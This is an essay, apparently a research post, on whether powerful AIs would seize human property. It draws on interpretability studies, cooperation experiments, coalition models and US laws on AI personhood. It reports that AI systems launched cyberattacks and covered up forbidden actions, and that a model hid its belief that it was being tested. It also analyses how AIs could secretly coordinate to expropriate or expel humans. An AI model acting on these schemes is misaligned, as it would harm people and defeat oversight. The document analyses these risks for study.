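Better evidence would have to come from interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain its models' mechanisms completely. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering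 by Google DeepMind's team. Both teams work at companies that built the models they study, so a lack of access does not explain these changes.

Lindsey also expects models to become harder to monitor through their outputs and written reasoning, because they do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An AI that could see only what another AI wrote would therefore learn less about it as models improved.

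The alternative is to examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it works. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a way to translate activations into ordinary language. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so the descriptions have to contain useful information. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

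Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to AI agents and asked them to investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. These agents did better than agents using the comparison methods, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. This supports Filan, because the agents learned about another AI's hidden tendencies by looking inside it. However, the tool's training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, and the researchers used independent methods to check what the tool had revealed about Claude Opus 4.6.

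Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, partly answer Assadi's worry about back doors. They compare each neuron of a modified model with the same neuron in the original, which helps an auditor find hidden behaviours that someone has trained into it. Two AIs that built an enforcer from a model they both knew could make the same comparison. But Shone and Dunlap also tested methods meant to make a model forget dangerous information, and most appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. Others may therefore have little reason to trust a claim that some ability or habit has been trained out of an AI unless they can check the result.

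These inspectors had advantages that a rival AI might lack. All of them could examine the model's internal workings, and Shone and Dunlap also had an earlier version for comparison. An AI might refuse a rival this access, because a rival with its weights could copy it and search it for weaknesses. The inspected models also had no chance to study the inspectors' tools and prepare for them, whereas an AI planning a theft would.

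Even developers have sometimes failed to foresee what their own models would do. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems launched cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and that his team put a lot of work into finding out why. Inspection that explains a theft afterwards is useful to a court, but an AI deciding whether to trust a powerful rival needs to know beforehand whether that rival will steal.

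The evidence up to December 2026 therefore supports Filan on the comparison with humans and Assadi on how far anyone could rely on the results. This could change quickly, because AIs may become much better inspectors. Filan also noted that engineers could design AIs to be easy to examine, which they can't do with people who already exist. But more capable AIs may also get better at hiding their intentions.

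### How humans could show that they are trustworthy

People can't read each other's minds, so they rely on records, deposits and agents. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of these arrangements on six language models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0% means everyone defected and 100% means everyone cooperated.

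| Arrangement | Gain achieved | Nearest equivalent for humans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | |
| Record of a partner's past games and of earlier partners' games | 23% | Detailed public record |
| Record of a partner's past games only | 32% | Simple public record |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% | Long business relationship |
| Mediator with a published plan | 70% | Readable AI agent |
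| Contract with payments that depend on conduct | 80% | Bond |

Repeated games, mediators and contracts don't require players to inspect a partner's inner workings. When more successful models became more common over time, all three achieved at least 99% of the possible gain. This shows that AIs can cooperate with partners they can't inspect if the surrounding rules are good enough. All the players were AIs, so the results don't show how AIs would treat humans.

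A bond is a deposit that its owner loses for breaking a rule. If a person could gain 10 by cheating and had a 50% chance of getting caught, a bond of more than 20 would make cheating unprofitable, whether or not the person was honest. But someone has to hold the deposit. In Tewolde and colleagues' games, the rules guaranteed that contracts would pay out. If AIs controlled the courts and the banks, they could take a human's bond along with the human's other property.

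Public records and audits avoid this problem because they reveal information without anyone handing over property. AIs could inspect a person's accounts, purchases and buildings without knowing the person's thoughts, much as auditors inspect a company. But more information doesn't always help. The models in *CoopEval* cooperated less when they also saw how a partner's earlier partners had behaved.

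Humans could also appoint an AI to act for them, as the previous section described, but that AI would be hard to verify for as long as other AIs are.

A simpler option is to put one's intentions in writing. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) studied a game in which one player holds a prize and chooses whether to share it equally or keep it all. Each player's strategy is a short document in ordinary language, so people could take part as easily as AIs. The player with the prize reads the other player's document, then acts on its own, as interpreted by a language model. "Mirror", a strategy that shares with anyone who would share with it, won a tournament of nine strategies with a score of 59.1, compared with 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always taking.

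The models mostly agreed about what the documents meant. Claude Opus 4.6 judged all 81 pairings; GPT-5.6 Sol reached the same decision in 79 of them and Claude Fable 5 in 78. All the disagreements were over borderline cases of how to classify another strategy's conduct, such as whether it was too generous to exploiters. AIs would have to make judgements like these to punish each other for robbing humans.

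Everyone in Glass's tournament holds the prize equally often, so a cooperative document is valuable because its author will later have something to share. Human owners facing much stronger AIs would rarely be in that position. Their documents also wouldn't determine what they do, as a player's document does in the game.

Assadi suggested that AIs could also train a model on human data to predict how people will behave. He said he would like to simulate a prospective business partner in a thousand scenarios to see whether they would commit fraud. A digital emulation of the person might allow this, and Assadi thought it would be about as open to inspection as an AI. Filan agreed that simulation could work for emulated humans but thought it would be much cheaper with AIs. Assadi replied that the difference in cost was not enough reason to exclude humans when they owned so much capital.

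Emulating a person would need technology far beyond today's brain scanners, and it would be dangerous for that person. An AI that could run a copy of someone through a thousand scenarios to check their honesty could use the same scenarios to find the most effective way to cheat them. Humans would be safer if AIs could get enough assurance from records and audits instead.

### How much verification a property rule needs

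A rule that protects human owners requires humans only to refrain from doing harm, not to perform difficult tasks or keep complicated promises. The assurance AIs need therefore depends on how much harm humans could do.

Suppose an AI owns 1,000 units of property. A human could destroy at most 1 unit and has a 5% chance of doing so in a given year, so the AI's expected loss is 0.05 units. Another AI could seize 200 units, but a thorough inspection has shown only a 0.1% chance that it will do so that year. The expected loss is then 0.2 units, four times as much. That chance would have to fall to 0.025% for the other AI to be as safe as the uninspected human.

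Harm done by the weaker party is also easier to deal with afterwards. An AI that loses 1 unit to a human can find out who was responsible and demand compensation, so it needs to detect the harm but not predict it. An AI that loses a fifth of its property to a rival may no longer be able to respond, so it has to know the rival's intentions in advance. Verification therefore matters much more between powerful AIs than between an AI and an ordinary human owner.

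Some humans could do far more damage. Filan thought that early AIs would have reason to attack humans mainly because humans might stop them or build other AIs with different goals. If the human in the example had a 5% chance of launching a rival AI that would seize 200 units, the expected loss would rise from 0.05 to 10. AIs would then want strong assurances, but they could get many of these without reading anyone's mind, by monitoring data centres and chip purchases. Assadi also pointed out that insurgents and terrorists have often seriously harmed much stronger opponents. Humans who kept this ability would have some bargaining power, but they would also give AIs more reason to watch or disarm them.

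So the difficulty of verifying humans could justify closely supervising a few dangerous assets, but it would be a poor reason to take everyone's houses and shares. AIs built like PrudentBot might still take them for other reasons.

An experiment could test whether AIs have an advantage in verifying each other. Researchers could train a group of capable models to keep agreements, but secretly train some of them to break an agreement once the stakes were high enough and to practise against the inspectors' tools until they were good at hiding it. One set of AI inspectors would examine the models' weights and activations, while another would see only their past conduct. A third set would use records of people's past conduct to predict who would cheat in similar games for real money.

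If inspectors could reliably predict which models would cheat, but only with access to the weights, AIs would have a basis for trust that humans lack. If that access added little, AIs would have to judge each other much as they judge humans, by their records and by what they stand to lose.

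## Would taking from humans make AIs fear being next?

If AIs judge each other by their records, a seizure of human property would go on the record of every AI that joined in. The precedent argument depends on other AIs seeing the seizure as a threat to their own property. Katja Grace gave some reasons why they might. She had doubted Hanson's claim that law could protect people from far more powerful AIs, but changed her mind somewhat after considering how law restrains the strong.

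Grace argued that a society of many agents might behave differently from one AI and one person. With only those two, it may seem that the AI should take the person's property whenever it would gain more from using it than it would lose by stealing it. Where no agent is stronger than the rest combined and there is no law, the strongest coalition of the moment takes what it wants, and the constant conflict harms the group as a whole. Law ends this when a very large group commits in advance to side with whoever is attacked. Grace uses "law" to mean that commitment, so a majority that rewrote the statutes to rob a minority would be breaking the law. She asked why the group's powerful members would stay committed.

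### Why a raid is hard to organise

One reason is that plotters risk punishment. They have to win over a majority, weighted by power, before word reaches anyone who would call on the rest to stop them. Those they approach also risk punishment for keeping quiet, so they have good reason to ignore the plotters or expose them.

A plot is more likely to be reported when power is widely spread, because the organiser needs more recruits. Suppose each AI that hears of a plot has a 5% chance of reporting it. Among 100 equally powerful AIs, an organiser needs 50 recruits for a majority, and the chance that none of them reports the plot is about 8%. Among three equally powerful AIs, the organiser needs only one recruit, and the chance that the plot goes unreported is 95%. Grace made the same point, arguing that three agents with as much power as everyone else combined could organise a takeover more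 easily than millions could.

AIs that can make conditional commitments might avoid this danger. Each could give a program a promise to support the seizure if AIs with more than half of all power promised the same. The program would keep the promises secret until that condition was met, and by then nobody could punish the AIs that had made them. An AI could also propose the seizure openly as a new law, unless the others already treated such proposals as an attack.

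Grace's other reason, which Hanson had also given, would still apply. One raid makes the next easier, because after a successful raid everyone has more reason to expect others to join another, which makes joining safer. Many members of the first majority should then expect a significant chance of being in the minority that is raided next. Some AIs may be confident of always being on the winning side, but if enough of the others aren't, the organisers of the first raid will struggle to find a majority.

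Neither reason depends on human feelings, but Grace considered whether compassion explains why people rarely rob the weak. To test this, she suggested looking at groups that most people wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. Her impression was that these groups usually fare much better than they would without law, but she had not studied the question much.

### What AIs would learn from a raid

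A raid on humans could frighten an AI by giving it evidence that its peers might rob it too. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 10% chance that most of its peers are opportunists, who would rob anyone weak enough, and a 90% chance that they would rob only humans. Suppose also that the chance of a raid on humans is 90% if most peers are opportunists and 30% if they are not. If a raid then happens, the AI should raise its estimate that most of its peers are opportunists from 10% to 25%.

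If both kinds of AI were equally likely to rob humans, the estimate would stay at 10%. So if the critics are right that almost any AI would rob humans when it could, AIs would learn little from a raid about the danger to themselves. The farmer who takes eggs from a hen is an extreme case, because honest and dishonest farmers all do it.

However, an AI does not have a strong reason to oppose a raid just because it would reveal bad news about the AI's peers. If they are opportunists, sparing the humans would not change that. An AI has a selfish reason to oppose the raid only if the raid would make later raids more likely or harm the AI in another way, such as by frightening other AIs into investing less. Grace's argument about expectations describes a way that one raid could cause another.

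### AIs that expect to become obsolete

Assadi pointed out that AIs could become obsolete while they still had savings to lose, which applies first to the least capable ones. In the conversation with Filan, he imagined A-AIs, B-AIs and C-AIs working together, with A-AIs the least capable and C-AIs the most. The A-AIs would be the weakest group left once the others had robbed the humans.

In an essay on this subject, guive compares such AIs to Martin Niemöller, the German pastor who turned against the Nazis only when they began targeting Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation.

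The argument from obsolescence works only if nobody knows which generation will be the last. Suppose everyone knew that the C-AIs would never have successors. The C-AIs could then take the B-AIs' savings without fearing the same treatment. The B-AIs would foresee this and have no reason to set a good example, so they could rob the A-AIs and the humans. The A-AIs could reason the same way and rob the humans first.

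Filan thought it conceivable that AIs would eventually become as good as physics allows. Assadi replied that the economy could keep changing even then, because fashions and ways of running companies change. An AI that was best at making one kind of children's bracelet could lose its work when children wanted another kind. Assadi called this very speculative, but the argument only requires that no generation can be sure it is the last.

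He also suggested that AIs might want to retire and enjoy their wealth, though he did not rely on this. A company building an AI to do work would prefer one that didn't want to stop.

People's treatment of animals is a difficulty for Assadi's argument. Filan pointed out that people kill pigs without worrying that AIs might one day follow their example. Assadi answered that animals don't themselves follow a rule against killing, and that most people have never thought about how future AIs might treat them, whereas AIs would know that more capable AIs were coming. Filan's impression was that even most people who work on the risks of AI are not vegetarian, which suggests that foreseeing more capable successors is not enough to make someone show restraint. But one person's diet has almost no effect on what AIs will do, while a powerful AI's vote could decide whether a seizure went ahead.

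### A strike by weaker AIs

The most capable AIs might not fear being next. Assadi argued that robbing humans could still harm them if it frightened the AIs they employed or traded with. Filan imagined that the strongest AIs made up 60% of the workforce and weaker AIs the other 40%, with humans doing no work. If the weaker AIs thought they might be next, they might stop working for the same wages, which Assadi called a general strike.

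Each weaker AI could, without organising with the others, ask for higher pay to cover the risk of losing its savings, just as lenders charge more when they doubt that a borrower will repay. Suppose the strongest AIs pay the weaker ones 40 units a year, and would have to pay 5% more, or 2 extra units, if they seized human assets. They would then gain from the seizure only if the assets yielded more than 2 units a year.

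Filan replied that the strongest AIs could also rob the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Human conquerors can't copy themselves onto land, so conquest might tempt AIs more than it tempts humans. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could destroy their computers before anyone seized them, which is easier than making land useless. Filan thought owners of very valuable computers would invest in protecting them, and both agreed the question was open.

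Assadi added that small, cheap models may always be best for simple, repetitive work. If the strongest AIs destroyed the existing small models, they would have to spend resources building replacements, but the new models would start without savings and might demand less protection for property.

The strongest AIs might avoid a strike more cheaply by promising the weaker AIs that only humans would lose their property. If the weaker AIs believed this, they would have no reason to ask for more pay.

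### How much fear would be enough

The risk that an AI would accept depends on how much humans own. Suppose humans own a share h of all wealth, and the AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already owns. The AIs' share rises from 1 − h to 1, so each AI's holdings are multiplied by 1/(1 − h). If the seizure also raises an AI's chance of later losing everything from zero to q, its average holdings become (1 − q)/(1 − h) times what they were. An AI that cares only about the average therefore gains only if q is less than h.

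The table gives illustrative figures for two levels of human wealth.

| | Humans own 1% | Humans own 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rise in each AI's holdings | 1% | 100% |
| Highest acceptable chance of losing everything | 1% | 50% |
| The same, if the seizure also shrinks all wealth by 10% | None | 44% |
| Highest acceptable chance of losing 99%, for a cautious AI | 0.2% | 15% |

The cautious AI in the last row values each doubling of its wealth equally. It would not accept any chance of losing everything, however large the gain, so the table uses a loss of 99% instead.

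Lost investment matters most when humans own little. If humans own 1% of all wealth, a 1% fall in total wealth would cancel what AIs gain by taking it, even if every AI's remaining property were perfectly safe. If humans own 50%, total wealth would have to halve, which is similar to the fall in Russia's national income after 1917.

If humans own a smaller share of property, AIs will be less tempted to rob them, but a robbery might also frighten AIs less, because fewer of them would have human partners or customers to lose.

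Filan raised the possibility that AIs might take only part of what humans own. Suppose humans own half of all wealth and the AIs take a tenth of it. Each AI's holdings rise by 10%. If the only risk the precedent creates for an AI is losing a tenth of its own property in the same way, the AI gains on average unless the chance of that is above 91%. Ten such seizures in a row would leave humans with about 35% of what they had. Fear of being next would therefore protect humans much less against gradual seizures than against a total one, at least while humans were rich.

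### When the AIs can safely drop the humans

The calculation does not show how large q would be, which depends on what the remaining AIs could do to each other after the humans had gone. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models a problem of this kind. Each party has a known amount of power, and any group with more than half of the total can expel the rest. The survivors share all the resources in proportion to their power. Nobody can make a binding promise not to expel a partner later, so each party must consider whether the group it is joining would last.

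A coalition is self-enforcing, or stable, if no stronger subgroup could profitably expel the rest and then remain stable itself. A single party is always stable, but two parties of unequal power are not, because the stronger one has more than half of the power and can expel the other. Three parties of unequal power are stable if none has more than half of the total, because any two that expelled the third would then form an unstable pair.

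Suppose three AIs have power 3, 4 and 5, and the humans together have 0.1. The total is 12.1, so a group needs more than 6.05 to expel the others. No single AI has that much, even together with the humans. The table lists every group that has enough, except all four parties together.

| Group | Power | Would it be stable? |
|---|---|---|
| AIs 3 and 4 | 7 | No, AI 4 has more than half |
| AIs 3 and 5 | 8 | No, AI 5 has more than half |
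| AIs 4 and 5 | 9 | No, AI 5 has more than half |
| AIs 3 and 4 with the humans | 7.1 | No, AI 4 has more than half |
| AIs 3 and 5 with the humans | 8.1 | No, AI 5 has more than half |
| AIs 4 and 5 with the humans | 9.1 | No, AI 5 has more than half |
| All three AIs | 12 | Yes |

The three AIs can therefore expel the humans without fear. Any two of them could then expel the third, but the weaker of the two would refuse, because it would be next. The AIs only need to know how strong everyone is, and don't have to read each other's code or agree that humans are a special class.

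The result changes if two AIs have power 4 and 5 and the humans have 2. Expelling a party takes more than half of the total power of 11, so no party can do it alone, but any two can. The stronger of the two would then have more than half of the remaining power and could expel the other. No pair is stable, so all three parties stay. The AI with power 4 protects the humans because it needs them as a counterweight to the AI with power 5.

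This protection comes from the humans' own power and is easily lost. If both AIs had power 5, neither could expel the other afterwards, so together they could safely expel the humans.

Stronger protection for minorities could also backfire, because AIs that are safer from each other can have less reason to keep humans around. Suppose a group needed more than two-thirds of the total power to expel the rest. In the example with 4, 5 and 2, the two AIs start with 82% of the power, so they could expel the humans. AI 5 would then have only 56% of the remaining power, too little to expel AI 4, so the AIs could trust each other.

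### Uncertainty about future power

The model leaves out fighting costs, lost investment and the precedent a raid sets. Most importantly here, it also assumes that power never changes. Suppose AIs with power 3, 4 and 5 expel the humans, and the AI with power 4 later grows to 5. The two strongest AIs now have 10 of the 13 units of power. They can safely expel the AI with power 3, because neither could expel the other afterwards. Yet the weakest AI had seemed secure when it helped to expel the humans.

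Sparing the humans would not by itself have saved AI 3, because their 0.1 units of power would have made no difference. A law that protected weak parties might have saved it. If the first raid destroyed that law, AI 3 made a mistake by joining in.

In a LessWrong exchange on this question, one commenter expected AIs that were indifferent to humans to vote for taxes that humans couldn't afford. Another replied that others could do the same to those AIs. The second commenter thought "hard property rights" are an equilibrium if shifts in power are uncertain and agents either dislike risk or gain from investment, trade and specialisation. The first accepted that this might be the crux, but wanted to know how much AIs would dislike risk and how large those gains would be.

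In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's coalition model, when parties have nearly equal power, only groups of certain sizes are stable: 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, with each size one more than double the last. Imagine 100 nearly equal AIs no longer restrained by law. The largest stable size below 100 is 63, so 63 AIs would expel the other 37. If everyone knew in advance which AIs would be in the 63, that majority would have nothing to fear from the end of the law. If power might shift unpredictably before the expulsion, each AI would face a 37% chance of being expelled.

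Even this would not deter an AI that cared only about its average wealth, as long as the raids destroyed nothing. It would have a 63% chance of increasing its holdings by about 59%, which would exactly offset its chance of losing everything. The earlier calculation left out gains from later raids, so it overstated how much such an AI would have to fear. Insecure property would reduce its average wealth only if fighting destroyed wealth or fear discouraged investment and trade.

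The cautious AI, however, would consider the gamble about as bad as losing three quarters of its wealth for certain, if the losers lost 99% of their property. If humans owned 1% of all wealth, it would refuse to rob them if the chance of this ending the law among AIs were above about 0.7%. If humans owned half, it would refuse only if the chance were above about 49%. So the first commenter was right to ask how much AIs would dislike risk, but the answer matters less once humans own a large share of the wealth.

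More formal work also supports the idea that changes in power encourage restraint. *Power fluctuations and political economy* (Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski, 2010) found that efficient arrangements are easier to sustain when the same party is less likely to stay in power, because this encourages political compromise. The result contradicts the common belief that a stable ruling group is better for the economy. It suggests that AIs that expected to gain and lose power would have good reason to compromise with each other. Humans who had permanently lost power could not offer compromise in return, because they would never hold power again.

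Mutual transparency would not remove this uncertainty, because an AI could know exactly what another intended and still not know which of them would be stronger in ten years. But AIs could deal with the danger by agreeing to protect any AI that became weak. The fear of being next would then protect humans only if AIs also feared that such an agreement would fail if they began by breaking the law that covered everyone.

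That fear would be strongest if there were many grades of AI, their fortunes often changed, and their savings depended on the old law. If humans owned only 1% of all wealth, even a small doubt about the new agreement could stop a seizure. The same doubt would do little to protect humans if they owned half of all wealth, or if a majority of AIs were sure of staying dominant.

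## Would the line between humans and AIs hold?

AIs could trust a new agreement more easily if robbing humans looked like a special case. Katja Grace thought a clean division in society could make it look like one, and that this might be the main danger in a world with many powerful AIs. Such a division would weaken both of her reasons for expecting AIs to keep the law: plotters risk punishment, and members of the majority fear being the next victims.

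If society is clearly divided into humans and AIs, each AI may already expect the others to side against humans. Plotters would then need to do less persuading in secret, and the other AIs might even punish one that objected. In the earlier example of a plot among 100 equal AIs, cutting each recruit's chance of reporting the plot from 5% to 0.5% would raise the organiser's chance of avoiding exposure from about 8% to 78%.

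The line between humans and AIs would also reassure AIs after the raid on human property. If no other division in society were as clear, it would seem natural to stop at humans, and another raid might not be as easy to organise.

But AIs may also be clearly divided among themselves, since developers give their models names and version numbers. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 20% chance that a raid on humans will lead to a raid on one of ten equally recognisable groups of AIs, and has no idea which. Its own risk is 2%. An AI that cared only about its average wealth would refuse to rob humans if they owned 1% of all wealth, but would rob them if they owned half.

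The division between humans and AIs would probably stand out more than the division between two generations of AI, which would have much more in common. Humans would differ from AIs in several ways at once, since they would do no useful work, need food and air, and have minds that nobody could copy.

### Alliances that include both

Grace concluded that humans would be safer among a vast range of robots and robot-human mixtures, because the law would then have no obvious place to stop. Trade and friendship across the line would also make it harder to guess who would side with whom. She thought it would be terrible to build in a clear division from the start, for example by giving humans and AIs different laws. Hanson gave the same warning on Overcoming Bias, where he advised making "them" and "us" less prominent and wanted the institutions that keep the peace to have as few formal differences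 in treatment as possible.

In *Chalmers Reply #2*, a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson recommended strong enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts. Older generations could use these to save for retirement and to pay younger generations to preserve old loyalties. If such contracts became deeply entrenched, Hanson expected descendants to hesitate before breaking them, because other contracts might fail too. If AIs also used them, the line would fall between the retired and the working rather than between humans and AIs. An obsolete AI living on its savings would then have the same kind of claim as a retired person.

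Assadi's suggestion that mixed coalitions might fight each other rests partly on the similarity between AIs and humans. Writing as guive in January 2026, he said that AIs don't seem to have a particularly alien culture, and that most leading models seem to share his values more than the average human does. This is a personal impression, and shared values would not stop an AI from joining a raid if it expected all the others to join.

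Even with very little power, humans could decide which of two closely matched all-AI coalitions had a majority. Suppose one bloc of AIs has 49.9% of all power, another has 49.7% and humans have 0.4%. The second bloc has a majority only with the humans' support, so it has reason to protect them. If the first bloc grew to 50.1%, neither bloc would need them.

### Property with human and AI owners

In the simulation by Axtell and colleagues, a meaningless tag was enough to divide a society, so a dividing line doesn't have to reflect an important difference. But everyone has to be able to tell where the line is, which would be harder if humans and AIs owned things together.

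Delaware, where more than a million businesses register, has proposed a legal form that might encourage this. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* describes an "artificial intelligence company" in which an AI agent would run daily affairs. The agent could direct the company to hold and sell property, take on obligations and sue in its own name. Delaware's Secretary of State and the chief executive of the company Norm Ai argued in Fortune (2026) that this would give people a defined entity to hold responsible and seek damages from. The Delaware House of Representatives' draft bill from June, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the new companies and a supervised testing programme.

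Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies has met resistance. In October, the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee wrote to the state's governor to request documents about it, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). The plan was still a proposal in November, when *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) explained how it would work.

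An AI can run a company without owning it. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026), Claudio Zucca points out that owners could create AI entities at almost no cost and split their activities among many of them. An outsider who saw a thousand companies run by AIs might not know which ones humans ultimately owned.

Mixed ownership would be less of an obstacle to a raid than it seems. Suppose a human owns half of company A, AIs own the other half, and A owns half of company B. AIs could take the human's wealth without dividing up either company, by canceling the human's shares in A. A's AI shareholders would then own all of A, including its stake in B. The AIs would only need to know who held each final claim, which share registers normally record. A human could hide behind an AI that posed as the owner, but would then depend entirely on that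 AI's honesty.

Mixed ownership protects humans mainly by giving some AIs a reason to oppose a raid. Suppose an AI manages 1,000 units of property for a human and charges 1% a year, or 10 units. At an interest rate of 5%, this income is worth 200 units. If a raid divided the property equally among 100 AIs, including the manager, the manager would lose 200 units and receive 10, so it would object.

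The organisers could offer the manager 300 of the 1,000 units in return for its support. The manager would then be better off than before, and the other AIs would still have 700 to divide. The manager's fee would therefore make the raid less profitable without necessarily preventing it. Humans could increase this protection by paying more. A 3% fee would be worth 600 units to the manager, but the owner would give up most of the income from the property.

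Spreading property among several managers might not help much. Zucca notes that many AI entities may run on the same model, so a single defect could cause harm across all of them at once. If a human's ten managers were copies of one model, an offer that tempted one would probably tempt them all.

### People who become partly digital

Emulated or enhanced humans would also blur the line between humans and AIs. An emulation of a person would run on the same kind of hardware as an AI but have that person's memories, relatives and legal history. AIs would have to decide whether their property rule covered emulations, and they might disagree.

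Emulated people could have strong reasons to protect the humans they had left behind, much as Hume thought women's ties to individual men could break up men's alliance against them. But if most rich or influential people became digital, the remaining biological humans would be a smaller and more distinct group with fewer powerful members.

Physical needs could also separate the two groups, even if no law mentioned humans. A commenter on Overcoming Bias imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. Everyone who already needed oxygen would receive a subsidy for it for life, but newcomers would have to buy their own. The rule would apply equally to everyone, and digital people would have no reason to mind it. Blurring the legal distinction between humans and AIs would not prevent such a measure.

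### Laws that make the line sharper

Many American lawmakers want a sharper line between humans and AIs. Their measures mostly concern legal personhood, the ability to have legal rights and duties. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, count at least four US states that explicitly prohibit it for AIs. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* names Utah, Idaho and North Dakota. Tennessee's bill to do the same became law in April 2026, according to FastDemocracy.

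Some proposals would go further. The Ohio bill would also prevent AIs from owning property, leading companies or marrying (Strohacker 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). Fox News describes a similar bill in Missouri. The Oklahoma House of Representatives announced a bill limited to personhood (*Maynard Files Trio of AI Safeguards*, 2026), and James reported plans for one in Kentucky (2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

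| State | What the measure does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | Stops government bodies from recognising an AI as a legal person | Passed |
| Idaho | Reserves legal rights and personhood for humans | Passed (2022 bill) |
| North Dakota | Bars legal personhood for AIs | Passed |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI, software and machines from the definition of "person" | Law since April 2026 |
| Ohio | Would bar personhood, property ownership and company leadership | In a House committee |
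| Missouri | Would bar legal status, property ownership and corporate roles | Introduced |
| Oklahoma | Would bar legal personhood | Passed the House |
| Kentucky | Would confirm that an AI is not a person or a shield from criminal liability | Announced in September 2026 |

The Ohio bill has made little progress. The Ohio House of Representatives' page for *House Bill 469* lists three committee hearings, the last on 13 November 2025, and no vote. Oklahoma's bill passed the House by 94 votes to 2, as LexBlog reported, but Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) lists no action after 21 April 2026.

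The sponsors wanted to protect humans. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites companies that had appointed robots as chief executives and attempts to run AIs for public office. Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, told the Oklahoma Voice that AI should have no more rights than a hammer.

These laws differ in how much they would limit AIs' control of property. Tennessee's definition of a person still includes corporations, as LegiPlex notes, so denying an AI personhood does not by itself stop it from managing a corporation's assets. Ohio's ban on AIs leading companies would prevent much of this. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* also defines AI broadly, to include software that can simulate humanlike learning or problem solving. That might cover a digital emulation of a person, who would then lose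 the right to own anything.

Hoel and Aguirre would welcome a firm line between humans and AIs. They argue that almost any rights for AIs, including the right to run companies without people, would start a slide towards a "rights monster" that leaves humans without power. They recommend that humans keep control of AI systems. If humans kept control indefinitely, AIs could never organise a raid, and human owners would not need the precedent argument.

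But if human control failed, the same laws could make a raid easier. Humans and AIs would already be separate legal classes, with full rights only for humans, so the AIs could reverse the rule without inventing a new category. They would also have no property to lose and, as Assadi warned, a common grievance against humans.

A ban on AIs owning property may reduce the chance that they gain enough power to rob humans, but increase the danger if they gain it anyway. The laws of 2026 don't settle whether AIs will be barred from ownership, since states can repeal them and Delaware was considering almost the opposite policy.

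### Do present models favour other AIs?

If AIs tended to favour each other, they might exclude humans even without a law to copy. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether language models prefer things that other language models describe. They collected human-written advertisements for 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films. Language models then wrote their own version of each text. The models received the relevant facts about each product and the full text of each paper, but only the title and year of each film.

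The researchers showed a model both versions and asked which product, paper or film it would recommend. They presented each pair in both orders because some models tended to choose whichever came first. Thirteen human research assistants made the same kind of choice without knowing who had written each text. The table shows how often models and humans chose the item with the machine-written description.

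| | Models, text by GPT-4 | Humans, text by GPT-4 | Models, text by GPT-3.5 | Humans, text by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The human choices help rule out the simplest explanation, that the machine-written texts were better. People also preferred some of these texts, but usually less often than the models did. The gap between people and models was largest for products and disappeared for films when GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries. However, only six people judged each type of text, and Laurito and colleagues call their human comparison preliminary. The models they tested are also far older than those in use in late 2026.

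Other experiments suggest that a model may favour its own writing in particular. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) studied models that screen job applications. According to an early abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), models preferred résumés they had written to those by humans or other models, even when the content was equally good. The bias against human-written résumés ranged from 68% to 88% across major models. TRAILS's *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds* also describes models preferring their own work to that of competing AIs.

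A preference for all machine-written text would separate AIs from humans, while a preference for text from their own model would also separate AIs from each other. In the second case, AIs would have more reason to fear that a raid on humans' property would be followed by raids on AIs.

Models can also learn a general habit of taking sides from their training text. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 language models complete sentences with openings such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which had not been further trained to follow instructions or suit people's preferences, favoured the group they called "we" and disparaged others. Some of the models with that further training did too. But "we" in these sentences need not mean AIs, so the study does not show that the models are loyal to other machines.

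These results are weak evidence about how AIs would treat property. Laurito and colleagues tested reactions to writing style and didn't tell the models whether a human or an AI was selling the product. A human seller could avoid the bias by asking a model to write the advertisement, although that might cost money. Recommending one product over another also carries no risk for the model. An AI deciding whether to rob humans would have to consider what other AIs would do next, which a mild preference for machine-written prose would hardly affect.

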